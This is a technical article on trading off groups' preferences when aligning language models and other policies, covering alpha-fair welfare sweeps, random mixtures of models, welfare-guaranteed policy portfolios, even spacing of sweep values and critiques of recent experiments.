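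| alpha | Alpha-fair sum minus penalty | Generalised mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (8.20, 2.80) | (8.20, 2.80) |
| 1 | (7.47, 3.53) | (6.86, 4.14) |
| 2 | (7.82, 3.18) | (6.40, 4.60) |
| 4 | (8.14, 2.86) | (6.04, 4.96) |
| → infinity | (8.20, 2.80) | (5.50, 5.50) |

In the middle column, the weights shrink as alpha grows while β stays the same. If every group has a utility of 5, each weight is 1 at alpha = 0, 0.2 at alpha = 1 and 0.04 at alpha = 2. The penalty gradually outweighs the utilities, and the sweep returns to the reference model, where it began. A developer looking only at the results might conclude that a higher alpha is bad for the worse-off group.

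The sum and the mean rank utility vectors identically, but they are no longer equivalent once the planner subtracts another term from them. The mean is the better choice here because it is in the same units as the rewards. Its weights are (1/n) × (M_p/u_i)^alpha, which sum to 1 when all groups have the same utility and to at least 1 otherwise. The higher weights make the updates less stable. At alpha = 2, the first update moves the probability of A from 0.80 to 0.17, and the next moves it to 0.99. Moving only halfway to the new value each time stabilizes the updates in this example.

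Another option is to apply welfare to the penalised utilities J_i. The weights are then J_i^(−alpha), rescaled to sum to 1, and the sum and the mean agree again. However, penalised utilities can be negative even when all the rewards are positive. With the uniform reference, a model that serves only group 1 gives group 2 an expected reward of 1.43, so subtracting the penalty of 1.51 makes group 2's penalised utility negative.

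### What a single network can represent

The convexity argument covers all response distributions, but a network of fixed size can produce only some of them. A developer may be able to train either of two networks but lack the training budget for a single network that behaves like a random mixture of both. The developer can still produce the mixture by storing both networks and choosing one at random for each request. The developer can also train one network on responses sampled from the mixture, but how closely it imitates the mixture depends on its capacity and training.

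In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) train one model to cover a whole frontier. They add a small set of trainable matrices to the original network and insert the preference weights into them. Training draws new preference weights at each step, so a user can later choose any weights without retraining. They prove that the model recovers the entire frontier with either linear or Tchebycheff scores, for almost every set of weights. The proof assumes that the model can reach the best possible score for every set of weights, and that the available models can represent every distribution over responses.

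Zhong and colleagues call both assumptions easy to satisfy. That seems optimistic, since they amount to assuming that neither limited capacity nor imperfect training matters. On a flat frontier without a divergence penalty, the linear version also has the earlier problem with ties, so training on random weights would almost never expose the model to a mixture of A and B. Adding the penalty removes these ties.

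Zhong and colleagues test up to ten preference dimensions in *Panacea* and report that the learned frontiers are convex, as their theory predicts. For the models trained with linear weights, this is weak evidence that the frontier has no dents, because an exact optimiser with linear weights returns only points on a convex outline even if the frontier has dents between them.

Rewarded soups, an older shortcut that Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains one model per objective and interpolates between their parameters. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (2024) points out that the user sets the objectives' weights after training, whereas ordinary linear scalarization needs them beforehand. Zhong and colleagues object that training never involves the intermediate weights, so nothing ensures that the interpolated model performs well at those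 weights.

In the best case, where the log-odds are linear in the parameters, averaging parameters produces the geometric mean of the previous section and not a random mixture. For example, a model's only parameter might be the log-odds of A against B. With a uniform reference and β = 3, the specialist for group 1 has a parameter of 3 and the specialist for group 2 has −3. Averaging these with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.6, so A's probability is 0.646, exactly the penalised optimum for those weights. Choosing one of the two specialists at random with the same weights gives A a probability of 0.59.

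Real networks aren't linear in this way. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A are the product of two parameters. The pairs (√3, √3) and (−√3, −√3) both give models that choose A 95% of the time, but their average, (0, 0), gives a model that chooses A half of the time. Starting both specialists from the same trained network makes such mismatches less likely but doesn't rule them out. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) takes its name from the linear approximation of a network near its starting parameters. It varies the coefficients that combine the helpfulness and verbosity objectives, and reports broader coverage and smoother trade-offs than a method that yields one compromise per training run.

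Averaging the probabilities of the next word differs from mixing whole responses, too. Suppose model A always answers a question about a budget deficit with "raise taxes" and model B with "cut spending", and that each keeps to its own second word whatever the first was. Averaging their probabilities at each word produces "raise spending" or "cut taxes" half of the time, which neither model would say. To reproduce the mixture, the weight on A has to change with each word. After a partial response h, it should be

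q × π_A(h) / (q × π_A(h) + (1 − q) × π_B(h)),

where π_A(h) and π_B(h) are the probabilities of writing h. After "raise", this weight is 1, and the response ends with "taxes". Drawing a model at the start and keeping it until the response is complete achieves the same result without the calculation.

### Fair on average or fair in each response

These results all use the welfare of averages. The even mixture of A and B has expected utilities of (5.5, 5.5), although every response gives one group a utility of 10 and the other a utility of 1. If the planner applies welfare to each response and then averages, C beats every mixture of A and B, as it did earlier with the geometric mean. At alpha = 1, C then scores 2.77 and every mixture scores 2.30, whereas the even mixture scores 3.41 under the welfare of averages.

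The average of welfare is linear in the response probabilities, so without a penalty, at least one single response always maximizes it. As the parameter varies, the optimum then jumps from A or B to C, as it did for the planner who had to commit to one policy.

With a penalty, the two criteria can move a model in opposite directions. This happens when A, B and C have equal probability in the reference model, alpha = 1 and β = 1. Under the average of welfare, the probabilities are proportional to the products 10, 10 and 16, so C's probability rises from 33% to 44%, whereas under the welfare of averages it falls to 22%.

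Many training methods apply the scoring function to each response, perhaps because reinforcement learning algorithms expect one number per response. Lu and Jiang define scalarization this way. To maximise the welfare of averages instead, a developer can keep a running estimate of each group's average reward and use the weights these estimates imply to compute a linear score for each response. This small change alters which kind of fairness the training optimises for.

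Fan and colleagues, who prefer the average of welfare, tested their algorithm for average Nash welfare in two simulated environments. It substantially outperformed the best mixture of policies that each serve one user. This fits the argument above, since a mixture's average welfare cannot exceed that of its best component.

Kim and colleagues base the choice of criterion on whether a policy runs once or many times, and language models are used in both ways. Someone who asks 100 questions and gets 10 or 1 each time with equal chance has an expected average of 5.5, with a standard deviation of 0.45. If the service instead assigns that person permanently to model A or B by a single coin toss, the expected average is the same but its standard deviation is 4.5. The planner should therefore draw separately for each request if the aim is fairness over time. A single consequential answer, or a public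 statement that all the groups read, has no repeated draws to average over, so the case for C is stronger.

In an ordinary conversation, only one person reads the response, so the other groups' rewards for it are hypothetical. An unequal reward vector therefore doesn't mean anyone else received a worse answer. If the reader agrees to disclose their group, it may be better to let the response depend on it than to look for one response that suits everyone.

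A model can also share benefits by remembering its past choices. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys desserts for a household with conflicting tastes and considers whose favourite it bought in earlier weeks. Taking turns makes the totals more even than independent draws would, but the assistant must keep a record of what each person has received.

### Early experiments on competing preferences

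*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) tests the maximin end of the sweep. It starts by observing that one reward model trained on everyone's comparisons implicitly averages the groups' preferences in proportion to their share of the data. When two simulated groups contributed equally, the reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When the majority contributed ten times as much data as the minority, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, worse than guessing.

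The proposed method sorts people into groups, learns a reward model for each, and repeatedly updates the language model in favour of whichever group currently has the lowest penalised utility. The updates must be small to avoid oscillation. With A, B and a uniform reference at β = 3, fully optimising for the worse-off group at each round would make A's probability alternate between 0.05 and 0.95, while small steps can keep it near the balanced value of 0.5.

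In one experiment, the small model GPT-2 wrote film reviews. Comparisons from the majority, which made up 80% of the data, favoured positive sentiment, and the rest favoured brevity. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while maximin training produced reviews that were positive and short. A second experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users and judging the results. For one pair of groups, the maximin model beat the original model in 57.8% of comparisons for one group and 55.6% for the other. A single-reward model trained on balanced data won 55.9% and 52.6%, and one trained on data with a ten-to-one ratio won 56.0% and 45.0%.

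Win rates are averages over responses, so a random mixture's win rate is the weighted average of its component models' win rates. No mixture of the single-reward models for this pair could give the second group more than 52.6%, which is below the maximin result. However, none of those models specialised in the second group's preferences, so the comparison omits the most useful component for a mixture. The test also used only 50 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate is about 7 percentage points if the comparisons are independent.

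Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combine the groups' rewards for each response with

(1/a) × log((1/n) Σ_i exp(a × r_i)).

They call the parameter alpha, but it is written here as a because it belongs to a different family and runs in the opposite direction. The formula gives the minimum as a goes to minus infinity, the mean at a = 0 and the maximum as a goes to infinity. For negative a, it ranks reward vectors the same way as the exponential welfare family with κ = −a, so it also accepts negative rewards. The formula is applied to each response before averaging, so the result is an average of welfare and mixing no longer has an advantage.

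According to *APPA*, the experiments with this formula tested five values of a (minus infinity, −1, 0, 1 and infinity) on one text summarisation task. Of all these experiments, they come closest to a sweep of alpha on a language model. Two of the five values favour the better-off groups, so only three lie in the range from the mean to the minimum.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, trained Google's small model Gemma-2B-it to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions. The data set has 2,554 questions, and each country is a group. They compared an adaptive rule, which gives more weight to countries where the model has performed poorly so far, with rewards based on the minimum, maximum and average across countries.

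The adaptive weights are proportional to exp(−10 × h_i), where h_i is a country's past score. These are the implied weights of the exponential welfare family at κ = 10, apart from a further step that changes the ratio of two countries' weights by a factor of at most e. A country whose past score is 0.1 lower gets about 2.7 times the weight. The rule returns to equal weights when the fairness index, which is Jain's index averaged over questions, reaches 0.9. It therefore tests roughly one intermediate compromise along with the extremes. The adaptive rule reached an index of about 0.99 on two of the reward measures. The model before reinforcement learning scored between 0.83 and 0.98, depending on the measure, so on some measures there was little room for improvement.

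He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, propose an algorithm called PAMA that needs no preset weights. They tested it on three models with two rewards each:

| Model | Parameters | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 125 million | positive sentiment, length |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | humour, length |
| LLaMA-2 | 7 billion | harmlessness, length |

In the training curves, PAMA ended with higher rewards than a fixed weighted sum in most comparisons. On GPT-2 XL, the weighted sum also made responses longer but did little to increase the humour reward. A second baseline, which adjusts its weights during training, was unstable and sometimes did worse than the fixed sum. All three tests rewarded long responses, so they cover a narrow range of conflicts between rewards.

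He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, which they define as a point where some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero. This is weaker than their informal description, a point where no objective can improve unless another gets worse. A model that always gives the same response to a prompt meets the formal definition, however bad the response is, because its training never samples an alternative.

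PAMA's way of combining objectives also limits which policies it can reach. For each choice, the algorithm estimates how much better the result was than expected on each objective, replaces negative values with zero and then uses the smallest value. It therefore reinforces a choice only if the result is better than expected on every objective. In the A-B example, A and B are each better than expected for one group and worse for the other, so the algorithm would reinforce neither and stay wherever it started, whether that was (8.2, 2.8) or (5.5, 5.5).

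Lu and Jiang compared PAMA with eight other algorithms, including linear weights, smooth Tchebycheff scalarization and Nash-MTL, which uses Nash bargaining to combine the directions in which different objectives would change the network. None of the nine maximises alpha-fair welfare of group utilities or mixes responses from several models. They tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as mathematics, programming and summarisation. The objectives were qualities of a response, such as accuracy and brevity, not the preferences of different groups.

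Lu and Jiang mainly find that training often improves some objectives while another deteriorates, which they call cross-objective interference. They count a run as interfering if an objective falls clearly below its earlier peak while another improves. On a set of mathematics problems, they ran 30 tests, including those of a tenth algorithm that they designed, and 19 met this definition. Of these, 18 were among the 20 runs on two Qwen2.5 models, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. On Qwen3-1.7B, only linear weights caused interference. PAMA failed to learn on two of the three models shown, possibly because the conciseness score started at its maximum, so few responses could beat expectations on every objective.

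A model can lose accuracy while moving along the frontier towards brevity, so a drop in one objective doesn't by itself show that training has missed the frontier. But a failure of training seems more likely here. Most of the mathematics problems presumably have a solution that is correct, clear and short, so the three objectives need not conflict much. The models also behave differently under the same procedure, although the set of possible responses is the same for all of them. When Lu and Jiang trained a Qwen2.5 model on accuracy alone, its final accuracy was 0.535, compared with 0.359 when they trained it on all three objectives with linear weights.

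The conflict is more genuine on the summarisation task. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 4, and their coverage of the source fell from 0.241 to 0.054. Their faithfulness rose because summaries this short contain few claims that could be wrong.

Lu and Jiang explain interference with a result about small training steps. If a step multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × s), where s is the combined score, and then rescales, the change in objective i is approximately

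η × Cov(r_i, s) = η × Σ_j w_j × Cov(r_i, r_j)

for a linear score. An objective therefore improves if the responses that score well overall also tend to do well on it. With A and B, the two rewards have equal variances and a covariance of the opposite sign, so group 2 gains only if its weight exceeds group 1's. Alpha-fair weights satisfy this condition whenever group 2 is worse off. On real tasks the condition explains only part of the pattern. Accuracy fell from its peak in mathematics even though it had a negative covariance with the score on fewer than 1% of the prompts.

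Lu and Jiang's algorithm raises an objective's weight when its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. With the highest target they tried, final accuracy on a Qwen2.5 model rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. The algorithm did not keep coverage from collapsing in summaries.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to test a range of values of alpha or p on a language model, or to use a random mixture of language models as a baseline, though the literature is large and one may exist. A mixture baseline would take little work, because its expected scores are averages of scores that researchers already report. In Lu and Jiang's study, the models trained only on accuracy, clarity or conciseness had final accuracies of 0.535, 0.134 and 0.000. Drawing one of the three with equal probability would give an expected accuracy of 0.223, well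 below the 0.359 of the model trained on all three objectives.

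## Choosing the values of alpha and measuring what was missed

Each value of alpha requires solving for another policy, so a planner can try only a few. Kim and colleagues choose the values so that a short list of policies, which they call a portfolio, carries a guarantee for all the values in between. They measure welfare by the generalised mean M_p, with p = 1 − alpha. For every p from minus infinity to 1, the portfolio must contain a policy whose welfare is at least ρ times the best attainable (the paper writes ρ as alpha). Because M_p is in units of utility, ρ = 0.9 allows a loss of at most 10% in those units.

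### Building a portfolio

The method starts near the maximin end, at

p0 = −ln N / ln(1/ρ),

where N is the number of groups. For 12 groups and ρ = 0.9, p0 is about −23.6, which corresponds to an alpha of 24.6. At p0 the mean of any utility vector is at most 1/ρ times its smallest entry, so the policy that is best at p0 is also good enough for every lower p, including maximin.

Everything else follows from one property of the means: for fixed utilities, M_p never falls as p rises. The best attainable mean, V(p), therefore never falls either. Suppose a policy π is best at p and its mean there is at least ρ × V(b) for some b above p. Then for every q between p and b,

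M_q(π) ≥ M_p(π) ≥ ρ × V(b) ≥ ρ × V(q).

Solving at p and b is enough to show that π is good enough at all values between them. The algorithm searches for a suitable b by repeatedly halving the interval from p to 1. It then solves for the best policy at b, adds it to the portfolio and searches again, until the latest policy is good enough all the way to p = 1. The argument holds for both the welfare of averages and the average of welfare, because M_p also rises with p in each individual outcome.

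The search also limits the size of the portfolio. It lowers b from 1 to a midpoint only when the current policy's mean is below √ρ times the optimum at that midpoint. So V grows by a factor of more than 1/√ρ from each chosen p to the next, except possibly at the last step. If κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest, V can grow by a factor of at most κ overall. The portfolio therefore has at most

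1 + 2 ln κ / ln(1/ρ)

policies, or O(ln κ / ln(1/ρ)). With κ = 10 and ρ = 0.9 this allows 44 policies, however many groups there are. The bound is usually loose, because the proof needs only the ratio of V(1) to V(p0), which may be far smaller than κ.

In the four-policy example without mixing, V(1) is 5.5 and V(p0) is 4, so the tighter bound is seven. At ρ = 0.9 the method chooses p = −6.58, 0.53, 0.64 and 0.82. It returns C at the first value and A (or B, which ties with A) at the other three. It returns A repeatedly because it compares A's mean at one p with the optimum at a higher p, and both rise with p. The portfolio {C, A} is exactly optimal at every p.

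A budgeted version fixes the number of solves in advance. It first solves at p0 and at 1. For each interval between neighbouring solved values of p, it then computes the ratio of the welfare of the lower end's policy to the optimal welfare, both evaluated at the upper end. This needs no extra solve because both policies are already known. It solves next at the midpoint of the interval with the lowest ratio. This version has no guarantee, since the ratio may be lower inside an interval than at its upper end.

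Both versions can save time by starting each solve from a policy found at a nearby p. Kim and colleagues prove that still using the best policy for p at a higher value q loses at most (q − p) × U × H × κ ln κ in welfare, where U is the largest reward per step and H is the number of steps. This bound limits the change in welfare but not the change in policy. When the best policy switches from C to A, welfare stays the same, but group 2 loses three of its four units.

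### What three experiments found

The healthcare experiment uses data from ARMMAN, an organisation in India that sends health information to mothers by automated voice message. Each policy allocates a limited number of weekly phone calls among 2,100 beneficiaries over 12 weeks. Kim and colleagues computed one policy for each of 200 reward functions that favour different ages, incomes and levels of education.

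In the disaster-relief experiment, which is synthetic, an agency divides aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods that differ in income, population density and distance from infrastructure. The 10,000 candidate policies apply priorities such as "lowest income first", weighted combinations of these priorities, or random orderings. The third experiment is also synthetic, and has a taxi that carries one passenger at a time and serves four routes on a 6-by-6 grid.

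For each portfolio, the table gives the lowest ratio of its welfare to the optimal welfare over a fine grid of p. The solve counts are for the main method only, since the budgeted method uses one solve per policy.

| Experiment | Policies | Solves | Main method | Budgeted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 1 | 2 | 0.924 | 0.938 |
| | 2 | 7 | 0.982 | 0.938 |
| | 7 | 69 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
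| Disaster relief | 1 | 2 | 0.706 | 0.885 |
| | 2 | 9 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| | 4 | 43 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Taxi | 1 | 17 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| | 2 | 30 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| | 3 | 44 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| | 8 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| | 10 | 144 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

In healthcare, a single policy comes within 8% of both the best average and the best minimum. Disaster relief needs more policies, although a single policy can do better than 0.706 there. The budgeted method's single policy reaches 0.885 because that method starts from a different value of p.

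The budgeted method then stays at 0.921 from two policies to five, possibly because it takes midpoints in p. The first midpoint between −23.6 and 1 is −11.3, where the smallest utilities already dominate the mean, so early solves may fall in a range where little changes.

In the taxi experiment, larger portfolios are sometimes worse. Adding a policy to a portfolio cannot lower its quality, but each row comes from a separate run with a different ρ, so the larger portfolios need not contain the smaller ones. The eight-policy portfolio also scores 0.87, below its target ρ of 0.9. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding exact optima. The guarantee assumes exact solutions, which a learning algorithm doesn't provide. The size bound also assumes strictly positive rewards, but the taxi earns nothing for moving and loses 10 points for an invalid pick-up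 or drop-off.

As a baseline, Kim and colleagues drew values of p at random between p0 and 1. In disaster relief, four such values gave an average ratio of 0.888, compared with 0.998 for the main method. But the baseline is rather weak. For 12 groups and ρ = 0.9, about 96% of the range from p0 to 1 corresponds to an alpha above 1, so most random draws miss the part of the sweep nearest the utilitarian end.

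All three experiments choose from finite sets of previously trained policies, so a ratio of 1.000 means that the portfolio is as good as anything in the set. Better policies may exist outside it, including mixtures of policies in the set. If the planner in the running example may mix A and B, the optimum is 5.5 at every p, and the quality of {C, A} falls from 1.000 to 0.727. With only 200 or 10,000 policies, one can also compute the welfare of each directly, so the number of solves matters mainly when each solve requires training a new policy.

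### Good welfare is not coverage

The guarantee covers only the welfare function's value. The set {C, A} has a perfect score, but it omits D and also B, which is group 2's best policy and ties with A at every p.

Kim and colleagues prefer a portfolio to the full group frontier, which is usually large, computationally demanding to find and not tied to any notion of welfare. A portfolio is short, and each policy in it is optimal for a welfare function that the decision-maker can name. For the healthcare programme, they show a portfolio of three policies and chart how each affects people by age and education. The argument for portfolios is strong when everyone accepts that the groups count equally and people disagree only about how much priority to give the worst-off.

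It is much weaker when the stakeholders reject equal weighting. A representative of group 2 who sees only C and A would rightly ask whether another policy does for group 2 what A does for group 1. A planner who presents the portfolio as the full range of reasonable options rules out such a policy without discussing it.

The method can handle unequal weights. If the weights w_i sum to 1, the weighted mean (Σ_i w_i × u_i^p)^(1/p) also rises with p, and the proof of the guarantee still works with ln(1/w_min) in place of ln N, where w_min is the smallest weight. The planner could build one portfolio for each set of weights that some stakeholder defends. These portfolios still wouldn't cover the frontier, but each stakeholder would find policies that are close to optimal by their own standard.

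### Spacing the values

A planner who wants to see the whole path of the sweep, not just enough of it for near-optimal welfare, should space the values evenly in 1/(1+alpha) rather than in alpha. This quantity falls from 1 at alpha = 0 to 0 at the maximin end, so a finite number of steps covers the range. Five values give alpha = 0, 1/3, 1, 3 and infinity.

*On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) doesn't propose this choice, but its worst-case results support it. With n parties, the share of the maximum total utility that alpha-fairness preserves in the worst case shrinks like n^(−alpha/(1+alpha)), so even steps in 1/(1+alpha) change the exponent by equal amounts. For 16 parties, each step between the five values above halves this share, up to constant factors. The worst-case share of the highest achievable minimum utility shrinks like n^(−1/alpha),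 so no spacing is even by both measures.

On the two-group ellipse from earlier, where u_1/u_2 = 4^(1/(1+alpha)), each even step divides the ratio of utilities by the same number. The distances between neighbouring policies are then similar:

| Spacing | Values of alpha | Distances between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| even in 1/(1+alpha) | 0, 1/3, 1, 3, infinity | 0.20, 0.25, 0.28, 0.27 |
| even in alpha | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.46, 0.19, 0.09, 0.06 |

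The second set puts most of its effort into policies that hardly differ, and still stops 0.22 short of the maximin point.

No fixed spacing suits every problem. In the earlier example with B at (1, 9.9), eleven evenly spaced values of 1/(1+alpha) would include no alpha between 0 and 0.1, and so would skip almost all of the movement from A to near-equality. The planner should therefore start with the even grid, then add values where neighbouring policies are furthest apart.

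*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) turns this idea into an algorithm for linear weights on two objectives. As the weight moves from 0 to 1, the outcome moves along the frontier at varying speed. If Φ(w) is the fraction of the frontier's length covered when the weight reaches w, the weights at which Φ equals 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1 (where N is now the number of steps) produce evenly spaced policies.

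Φ is usually unknown, so SURF estimates it while training. It starts from evenly spaced weights, trains each policy for a while, and adds up the straight-line distances between neighbouring outcomes. It interpolates the running totals to estimate Φ, moves the weights part of the way towards the values computed from that estimate, and continues training from the current policies.

In the language-model example with two responses, A and B, an even reference model and β = 3, weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give penalised utilities with distances of 2.1, 4.1, 4.1 and 2.1 between consecutive points. Changing 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.324 and 0.676 makes all four distances about 3.1.

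The convergence proof assumes a smooth frontier along which the outcome always moves at a positive speed, so it excludes corners and jumps. For two groups, a planner could apply the same procedure to alpha by using 1/(1+alpha) in place of the weight. The procedure would skip a range of alpha in which the policy stays the same, but at a real jump it would keep narrowing the range of alpha it tests without finding a policy in the gap.

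In experiments on Deep Sea Treasure, the largest gap between neighbours was 17.2 times the smallest with even weights and 1.5 times with SURF. On Fishwood, a simpler task in which an agent divides its time between fishing and gathering wood, the ratio was already down to 1.8 with even weights. SURF lowered it to 1.1 but did not improve the quality of the frontier, so correcting the spacing is worthwhile only when the first pass is uneven.

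Jiang, Huang and Chen also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for faithfulness to the source. The gap ratio fell from 5.9 to 2.9, but its standard deviation under SURF was 5.4. They explain that each estimate used only 64 prompts, so one unusually short or long gap could greatly change the ratio. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean) depends less on the extremes. It fell from 0.65 to 0.30, which is better evidence that the spacing improved.

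### Measuring what is missing

Before measuring coverage, the planner should put the groups' utilities on comparable scales, because every distance depends on the units. The planner should also remove dominated policies, which learning algorithms can return even at a finite alpha.

Several common measures serve different purposes. The largest gap shows where to add a value of alpha. Hypervolume, the size of the dominated region, is higher when the policies are both good and varied. If the true frontier is known, the inverted generational distance measures coverage directly, as the average distance from the frontier's points to the nearest policy found. If it is unknown, one can merge the undominated policies from every method tried and use those as a stand-in, as *Approximating Pareto Frontiers in Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization via Hashing and Randomization* (2026) does. The stand-in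 cannot reveal a region that all the methods missed.

For the portfolio {C, A}, these measures capture what the welfare guarantee does not. D is 3.1 from its nearest neighbour in the portfolio and B is 6.7 away, so the inverted generational distance, averaged over all four policies, is 2.5. The portfolio's hypervolume measured from (0, 0) is 22, compared with 30.4 for all four policies. Measured from (1, 1), the figures are 9 and 11.4, and B contributes nothing because its utility for group 1 is no higher than the reference point's.

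de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, criticise hypervolume for this dependence and for favouring the middle of the frontier. They also warn about sparsity, the average squared distance between neighbouring policies, which can mislead when one set has more policies than another. *LEMUR* (2026) gives an extreme case: a method that collapses to almost a single policy can have a low sparsity, which looks like dense coverage. Even spacing can deceive in the same way. On Deep Sea Treasure, averaging the parameters of trained models gave a gap ratio of 1.04, better than SURF's, but the resulting policies were not on the frontier.

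With three or more groups, the sweep traces only a curve on the surface of Pareto-optimal policies, and measures of spacing describe only that curve. Even if the spacing is perfectly even, the planner needs policies from another method to see what the sweep missed. The planner can draw some sets of group weights at random, solve for each at a fixed alpha such as 1, and add a few policies found by aiming at reference points that stakeholders propose. The planner can then measure how much better off each of these policies makes some group than the closest match in the sweep does.

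On the ellipsoid u_1² + 4u_2² + 16u_3² = 1, the unweighted sweep misses both (0.5, 0.3, 0.156) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.112), but only the second omission is likely to matter to anyone. One policy in the sweep gives every group within about 4% of what it gets at the first point. At the second point, group 2 gets 39% more than it does under any policy in the sweep.

### A sweep in production

Pinterest uses a sweep to choose how its main feed ranks posts. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*. It has two objectives, the number of posts that people save and the number of related posts that they see. For each request, a trained model predicts both objectives under each of 49 settings of the ranking formula, and the system picks the setting with the best weighted sum. The paper calls the weight on the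 second objective alpha. Changing alpha requires no retraining, so one model provides the whole sweep.

Zhou and colleagues tried 25 values of the weight, using logged requests for which the system had chosen the setting at random. They removed the dominated policies and tested three of the rest on live traffic for two weeks.

| Weight | Saves, predicted | Saves, live | Related views, predicted | Related views, live |
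|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

The predictions ranked the policies correctly, and Zhou and colleagues report correlations of 0.999 and 0.986 between predicted and live effects. Correlations based on three points are weak evidence of accuracy. The predicted gain in related views was about four times the live gain at a weight of 0.24, and the prediction had the wrong sign at 0.21.

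The useful policies also lie close together. In these tests and in a second round with different weights for different kinds of user, every weight was between 0.07 and 0.35, so most values in an even grid from 0 to 1 would fall outside that range. Testing the extra values takes little computation here, because each needs only an evaluation on stored data. Zhou and colleagues add that a single weight is not enough for more than two objectives.

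### Signs of trouble

If training gives the same policy over a range of alpha, the optimum may be staying at a corner, or training may have stalled, especially if each run starts from the previous policy. Retraining from scratch at one value in the middle of the range helps to tell these apart. If the policy is still the same, the planner should try values beyond the range.

If the policy jumps suddenly between two values of alpha, the planner can try more values between them. If the gap shrinks, the grid was too coarse. If the same two policies remain on either side, the attainable set probably has a dent or consists of separate points, and no value of alpha will fill the gap. The planner can then mix the two policies, if that is acceptable, or aim at a point between them. Where mixing is possible, changing smooth Tchebycheff weights moves the policy gradually, so a persistent jump in that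 case suggests a problem with training.

Variation between training seeds limits how fine a sweep can usefully be. In SURF's tests on a control task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, evenly spaced weights gave an average gap ratio of 75 over eight runs, with a standard deviation of 97, so a single run would have given almost no information about the spacing. It is worth training at least a few values of alpha with several seeds to measure this variation. If policies trained at the same alpha differ as much as policies at neighbouring values, adding more values will only add noise.

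Some developers train one network that takes the preference as an input. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that such a network can score well on the standard measures while ignoring that input, because those measures depend only on the set of outcomes. They propose computing the rank correlation between each objective's weight and the result on that objective. For a sweep of alpha with two groups and mixing allowed, the corresponding test is the correlation between alpha and the worse-off group's utility, because that utility should never fall as alpha rises. With more groups this test is unreliable, because the lowest group utility can fall as alpha rises even when every policy is optimal.

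For any number of groups, the planner can check the training by scoring every trained policy at every alpha in the sweep. Each policy should have the highest welfare at the alpha for which it was trained. If another policy scores higher there, training did not find the optimum for that alpha, and the planner can substitute the better policy without more training.
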